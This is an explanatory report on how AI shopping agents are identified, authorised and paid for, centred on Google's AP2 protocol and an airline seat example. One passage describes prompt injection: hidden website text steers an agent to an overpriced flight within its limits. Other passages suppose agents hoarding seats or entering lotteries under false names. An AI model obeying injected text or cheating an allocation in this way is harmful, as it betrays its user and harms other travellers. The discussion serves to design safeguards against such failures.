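An airline that suspects agents of hoarding its seats has to identify the agents involved before it can test the suspicion or change its rules. Engineers and payment companies have proposed several technical measures that provide different information about an agent.

| Question | Measure | Flight example |
|---|---|---|
| Whose agent is this? | Agent identifier | The airline learns which company runs the agent. |
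| What may it do? | Delegation token or mandate | The traveller allows one ticket to Lisbon for up to 300 euros. |
| What did it do? | Activity log and signed receipts | The agent held two seats, bought one and released the other. |
| Who gets the seat? | Allocation rule | The airline sells to whoever orders first, or draws lots. |

Companies have put far more work into identity, permission and records than into allocation, although a better allocation rule would do the most to help the ten travellers in the seat-holding example.

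### Identifiers and delegated authority

An agent identifier is a label on a message or web request that shows that an AI agent sent it, and which one. With this label, a guesthouse owner who receives a friendly request for a discount would know that software wrote it. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues suggest that the identifier could carry further details, such as who deployed the agent.

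A plain label is easy to fake, so the payment schemes described below rely on digital signatures. The signer computes a signature from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the secret key signed the message and that nobody has changed it since.

The airline also needs to know whether the agent acts for the traveller it names. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends the standards behind "sign in with Google" buttons to check this. One token identifies the user, another describes the agent, and a delegation token links the two and sets out what the agent may do. Because the agent never needs the user's password, this would remove one of United's reasons for restricting outside agents. The paper also proposes turning a user's everyday instructions into exact access rules that ordinary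 software can enforce.

A delegation token might let an agent log in and change bookings, but to buy a ticket, the agent needs a narrower permission that covers the flight and the price.

### A flight purchase under Google's payment protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards (Google, *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). AP2 is built around mandates, which are signed digital records of what a principal has allowed an agent to buy and on what terms. A checkout mandate covers the goods, and a payment mandate covers the money. Each can be open, meaning it sets limits for a future purchase, or closed, meaning it approves one specific purchase.

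Suppose the traveller in Vienna wants her agent to buy the Lisbon ticket while she sleeps, as soon as a suitable seat costs less than 300 euros. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, and the flow in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* would apply to her purchase as follows:

1. The agent repeats back what it has understood. A trusted screen, which must run on ordinary code and not on a language model, shows her the limits, and she approves them, for example with a fingerprint.
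2. The software behind that screen signs two open mandates. The checkout mandate lists the airlines and flights she accepts, and the payment mandate states the card and the maximum amount. Both contain the agent's public key, so another agent cannot use them.
3. During the night, the agent finds the direct flight at 270 euros. The airline signs a checkout with the flight, the price and the conditions.
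4. The agent signs two closed mandates with its own key. Both contain a hash of the airline's checkout, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the flight or the price.
5. The agent sends the payment mandates to the credential provider, such as a digital wallet that stores her card. The provider checks the price against her limit and issues a payment token for this purchase.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the airline. The airline checks that the flight is on her list and that the checkout is its own. Its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this checkout and takes the money.
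7. The airline and the processor return signed receipts.

If she is awake, she can look at the final flight and price and sign the closed mandates herself.

Each company receives only part of the information. The bank's side can check the amount, the card and the recipient, but the payment mandate contains only the hash of the checkout, not the flight. The airline can check the flight, but the checkout mandate doesn't contain her 300-euro limit, and the agent can conceal which other airlines she would accept. This helps her bargain. The protection is incomplete because the payment processor checks the payment mandates, and AP2 allows an airline to be its own processor. Such an airline might learn her limit too late to raise this fare, but it could use the limit to price her next trip.

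The mandate would also settle whether "under 300 euros" covers a 270-euro ticket plus a 45-euro bag. The total of 315 euros exceeds the limit, so the credential provider would have to refuse the payment. Even with a limit of 400 euros, the airline would have to reject the basket if the bag is a separate item not on her list.

AP2 defines only two kinds of limit for the checkout mandate, a list of merchants and a list of acceptable items with their quantities. An instruction like "any Friday flight that lands before six" fits neither. The agent would have to look up suitable flights before she goes to bed, or the companies would have to define a new kind of limit, which AP2 permits. If the airline cannot tell whether a flight fits her wishes, it can also return an error and have the agent ask her.

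Two parts of the design depend on trust in the agent or its developer. Either the traveller or the company that provides her agent can sign a mandate. If the company signs, the record proves only that the company vouches for her consent, which is weaker evidence when she and the company disagree. AP2 also bars an agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one, so that it does not buy two tickets on one permission. But other parts of the specification treat the agent as a potential attacker, so a careful credential provider would keep its own count rather than rely on the agent to follow this rule.

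### What the records settle in a dispute

The two mandates and their receipts remain after the purchase. To use them as evidence, an investigator repeats the signature checks and recomputes the hash to confirm that all four documents concern the same ticket.

| The traveller's complaint | What the signed records show |
|---|---|
| She never asked for a ticket. | Whether she or her agent's provider signed a mandate for it |
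| The ticket cost too much. | Whether the price was above the signed limit |
| The ticket is for the wrong day. | Which flight the airline sold, and whether it was on her list |
| A much better flight cost 10 euros more. | Only that the agent stayed within its limits |
| The airline's page promised a free suitcase. | The conditions in the signed checkout, but not the page the agent read |

The records reliably show what the user permitted, but give little evidence of whether the agent chose well. Mastercard acknowledges that a payment may be technically authorised without reflecting what the user intended. Prompt injection can exploit this gap. For example, hidden text on a website could steer the agent to an overpriced flight, and every signature would still be valid as long as the flight was under 300 euros and on the list.

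The evidence will probably help airlines more than travellers, because a valid mandate gives a merchant the proof of authorisation it needs to avoid bearing the loss from a disputed purchase. A traveller whose agent made a poor choice within its limits would then have to turn to the agent's developer. She therefore has good reason to keep the limits tight, since a mandate for any flight up to 1,000 euros leaves her little to dispute.

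AP2 provides evidence but does not determine who pays. Its specification leaves out the rules for disputes and how long companies must keep the records. AP2 also gives banks no automatic way to obtain the checkout mandate, which the agent or the airline holds, although the specification says one would be very useful. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), panellists at a banking conference in November discussed how banks could verify what a shopper had delegated, because a bank may see only what the agent spent.

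### The card networks' schemes and x402

AP2 starts from the user's permission, whereas Visa puts more weight on recognising the agent. Visa replaces the card number with a token tied to one agent, so a thief who copies the token cannot use it with another. It also vets the companies behind agents, which it calls "Know Your Agent". Under its Trusted Agent Protocol, agents sign their web requests so that a shop can tell an approved agent from an unknown bot before any payment. This would make fraud checks less likely to block a legitimate agent.

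Mastercard's Agent Pay also uses tokens, with limits on what the agent may spend. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues point out in *SoK: Blockchain Agent-to-Agent Payments* that the network has to authorise each payment separately, which suits a 270-euro ticket but is cumbersome for thousands of tiny payments.

The x402 protocol, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched in 2025, is designed for such tiny payments. When an agent requests something from a server, the server replies with a price. The agent signs a payment in a stablecoin, a digital currency tied to the value of ordinary money, and repeats the request. A service called a facilitator checks the payment and settles it on a blockchain, and the server delivers what the agent requested. The agent needs no account with the seller. This could make it practical to charge a fraction of a cent for each fare search, as Tomašev and colleagues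 suggest doing to discourage floods of requests.

Used alone, x402 offers less protection for the ticket itself. The seller learns that the money has arrived, but the basic exchange does not show what the traveller wanted. Zhang and colleagues warn of a gap between payment and service, and of misuse under valid authorisation. The protocols can also be combined, as in an example in AP2's documentation where the agent pays through x402.

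Many shops do not use any of these schemes yet. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for baskets and checkouts, supports AP2 mandates, but according to UCP's *AP2 Mandates* they apply only when both the business and the shopping platform have adopted them. Some users give their agents a card number instead. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that JPMorgan Chase blocks agents' purchases with its cards, while agents already use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup. The payment company Stripe completes purchases with a one-time virtual card, but merchants complain that it costs them more to accept.

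### Logs that several companies pool

Mandates and receipts cover the purchase but not the searches, messages and abandoned holds that came before it. Chan and colleagues propose activity logs to record these steps, with more detail where an agent could do more harm. Researchers need logs from many agents, and often from several companies, to find out how spare holds affect other travellers.

In the town with ten restaurants, for example, a combined log would show that only 20 guests had made 200 reservations, because the same identifiers would appear in all ten restaurants' logs. The combined log would show this even if the agents had spread their reservations over several platforms.

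If the logs also record the model behind each agent, researchers can check whether agents that run on the same model tend to make the same choices. Suppose 90 of 100 orders for one flight come from agents on one model. That share is expected if the model handles 90% of all orders, but if it handles 30%, the model or the information its agents receive probably contributed to the crowding. An airline can't make this comparison from its own sales alone because it doesn't see the orders that went elsewhere.

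The shared identifier that makes this research possible also threatens privacy. Anyone with the combined log could follow a person from a clinic to a hotel to a restaurant, and see the trips she considered but didn't take. An independent body could reduce this risk by replacing each name with a code that changes every day. Researchers could still find someone who holds ten tables for the same evening if the agent booked them all on one day, but they could no longer tell whether the same people miss their flights month after month.

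Companies should probably not receive the pooled data, because current data on competitors' fares and bookings could help them keep prices high. Old or summarised data would be enough for most research and would help companies less.

### Why permission does not decide who flies

*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026), a survey of how trading rules affect prices and outcomes, argues that agent commerce lacks a layer for allocation. The Model Context Protocol lets an agent reach a seller's tools, and x402 lets it pay. ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, records agents' identities and feedback from their past clients. None of them determines who gets a resource when many agents want it.

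The seat-holding example supports this argument, because all ten agents could have perfect identifiers, valid mandates and complete logs, and five travellers would still miss the flight. AP2 would not catch the spare holds, which are free and so need no payment mandate. The agents for the five travellers who do fly each pay for one ticket, as their travellers allowed.

Sellers do have allocation rules. An airline usually sells to whoever orders first at the current price, and no payment protocol needs to change that. Aldridge argues that designers have paid little attention to whether these rules still work when the buyers are agents. The survey also promotes Aldridge's own matching method, and Aldridge discloses a link to a company that develops one of the trading systems it describes. This calls for some caution about the proposed solutions but is no reason to reject the argument.

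### Ten seats under different rules

In the original example, each traveller values a seat at 100 points and a spare seat at another 5, and the agents place their holds in random order. The table shows the results for the same ten travellers under other rules.

| Rule | What the agents do | Travellers who fly | Points left to the travellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue with free holds | Hold two seats each | 5 | 525 |
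| Queue in which speed costs 10 points | Buy speed and hold two seats each | 5 | 425 |
| Deposit of 6 points, lost if the hold goes unused | Hold one seat each | 10 | 1,000 |
| Lottery for places in the queue | Hold two seats each | 5 | 525 |
| Lottery with one seat per traveller | Ask for one seat each | 10 | 1,000 |
| Batch auction | Bid 100 for a seat and 5 for a spare | 10 | 950 |

A queue rewards fast agents. Suppose a developer sells a connection that puts a traveller ahead of everyone without it. If nobody else has it, buying it raises her expected payoff from 52.5 points to 105. If everyone else has it, buying it keeps her from coming last and raises her expected payoff from 0 to 52.5. She gains 52.5 points either way, so at a price of 10 points all ten travellers buy it. The order is then random again, and together they have lost 100 points. Aldridge describes the same kind of race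 among high-frequency traders, who have to invest in speed to avoid losing to faster rivals.

A deposit deters agents from holding spare seats only if the traveller can lose it. The airline could offer refunds until some hours before departure, so that travellers could change their minds while someone else still had time to book the seat. Because a deposit is a payment, the traveller would also have to authorise holds under the payment mandate, and the holds would appear in the payment records.

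The right deposit is harder to determine. If one traveller values a choice of seats at 20, she pays the 6 points, nine people fly, and the group's total falls from 1,000 points to 920 before subtracting the lost deposit. On a half-empty flight, the same hold harms nobody, so there is no reason to charge for it. The airline could therefore raise the deposit as the flight fills up.

A lottery that only decides who goes first removes the advantage of speed, but it changes nothing in this example because the order was already random. The first five agents still take all the seats. To prevent this, the airline has to limit each traveller to one seat, or give everyone a first seat before anyone gets a spare.

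This is where allocation depends on identity. If 20 travellers enter a fair lottery for ten seats, each has a 50% chance. A traveller whose agent enters her a second time under a false name raises her chance to about 74%:

1 − (11/21 × 10/20) ≈ 0.74.

The two fractions give the chance that neither of her entries is among the ten the airline draws from 21. An agent can easily create false names, so a lottery without identity checks would mostly reward cheating.

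In a batch auction, the airline collects bids for a fixed period, say an hour, and treats them as simultaneous. The ten highest bids win, and each winner pays a surcharge equal to the highest losing bid. Ten bids of 100 for a first seat beat ten bids of 5 for a spare, so everyone flies and pays 5. The airline receives the 50 points missing from the table. Speed no longer matters, and the airline knows the total demand before it gives anyone a second seat.

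The auction looks less attractive with an eleventh traveller. The highest losing bid is then 100, so the ten winners pay everything the seat is worth to them and the airline collects the entire gain. A lottery would leave the travellers with 1,000 points, but it ignores urgency. A traveller on her way to a wedding, who values the seat at 300, could win it in the auction for 100, but she might lose the lottery. A richer traveller with no special reason to fly could also outbid her, so an airline might reserve a few seats for urgent cases.

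Batches also make people wait. Aldridge cites evidence from the Taiwan Stock Exchange, where shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade after the exchange replaced frequent batch auctions with continuous trading in 2020. An hour's delay matters far more to a passenger whose flight has just been cancelled than to someone booking an August holiday in March.

Processing orders in batches would help the thousand agents that all order at midnight, even without an auction. If each agent sends a ranked list of flights, the airline can fill all ten flights instead of turning most agents away from one. This is simple when one airline runs every flight, but a competition authority would probably object if several airlines jointly decided which passengers each of them gets.

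No allocation rule can satisfy every traveller when they all want the same thing. In one of Aldridge's examples, three agents rank three products in the same order, and each of the six possible allocations leaves at least one agent with less than it could expect from a random draw. In Aldridge's method, each agent reports how much its user cares about a few features, such as price and battery life, and the method detects in advance when this problem is present. In 100 simulated markets with ten shopping agents each, it reduced the share of agents that did worse than the average random draw from about 50% to 16%. Letting the agents choose in turn did about as well, and agents could sometimes gain by misreporting their users' wishes. An airline would lose little by trying the simpler rule first.

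The best rule depends on the situation, and it does not always have to decide who gets what. For the group orders in *Worse Together*, blocking checkout until an agent had read its messages helped a lot.

### Identity checks that shut out rivals

A company that decides which agents to trust can also decide which agents to exclude. AP2 lets sellers and banks accept signatures from a list of trusted agent providers, and Visa vets agents itself. Suppose a large booking site puts only its own agent and those of two partners on its list. A small company's agent may search more websites and find cheaper flights, but it cannot complete a purchase. The booking site can justify the exclusion on security grounds, and sometimes that justification will be valid.

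Chan and colleagues discuss this danger under the heading of concentrated power. One remedy is to let travellers sign with their own keys, which AP2 also supports, so that an agent doesn't need a well-known provider to vouch for it. Regulators could also require large platforms to publish their criteria and accept every agent that meets them. The airline could still reject an agent for what it does, such as holding seats it never uses.

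Weak identity checks have costs too. An opinion piece, American Banker's *Banks need to be at the table*, compares the present with the early years of online shopping, when companies let people pay without presenting a card before they had good protection against fraud. The resulting fraud cost the industry billions. Small sellers might suffer most if this happened again, because they have less money to absorb losses or build their own checks.

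### The warning by six banks

On 22 September 2026, NatWest, Bank of America, ING, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank published joint principles for shopping by AI agents. According to Reuters' *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), the banks support the technology but warn that it is advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protections. In their report, they say customers worry that agents will buy the wrong thing, spend too much or lose customers' money to fraud, and that customers do not know whom to turn to afterwards.

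The banks object especially to agents that ask for card details and type them into websites, and to agents that steer users towards payment methods with weaker protection. They want sellers and banks to know when an agent is involved. They also want more openness about how agents decide, safeguards for customer data, freedom for consumers and merchants to choose their services, and systems that work together. PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) adds that the banks want a record of what the customer asked for, what authority she gave, and what happened before and after payment.

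The banks' request for a record is reasonable, although they have their own interests in the matter. They often bear the first cost of a disputed card payment, and they lose business if agents move customers to other ways of paying. AP2 meets only part of the request. Its mandates show the agent's authority and the purchase, but not the offers the agent rejected or a refund that failed to arrive.

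The technology companies do not appear to have answered the banks jointly. Pizzolato (2026), in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?*, notes that payment companies and financial start-ups were already moving ahead when the banks published their principles. The FIDO Alliance's work is probably the closest to an industry response, although it began earlier. The alliance's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, called for open standards and verifiable human authorisation in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), four days before the banks' report. Kaushik, its chief technology officer, writes that today's payment systems are built on the assumption that a person is at the checkout, and offer little way to prove what a user wanted.

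The banks and the alliance thus largely agree on what a single purchase needs. The proposals Reuters lists would make it easier to find out who bought the last seat and whether the agent had permission, but they leave the airline to decide who should have got the seat.
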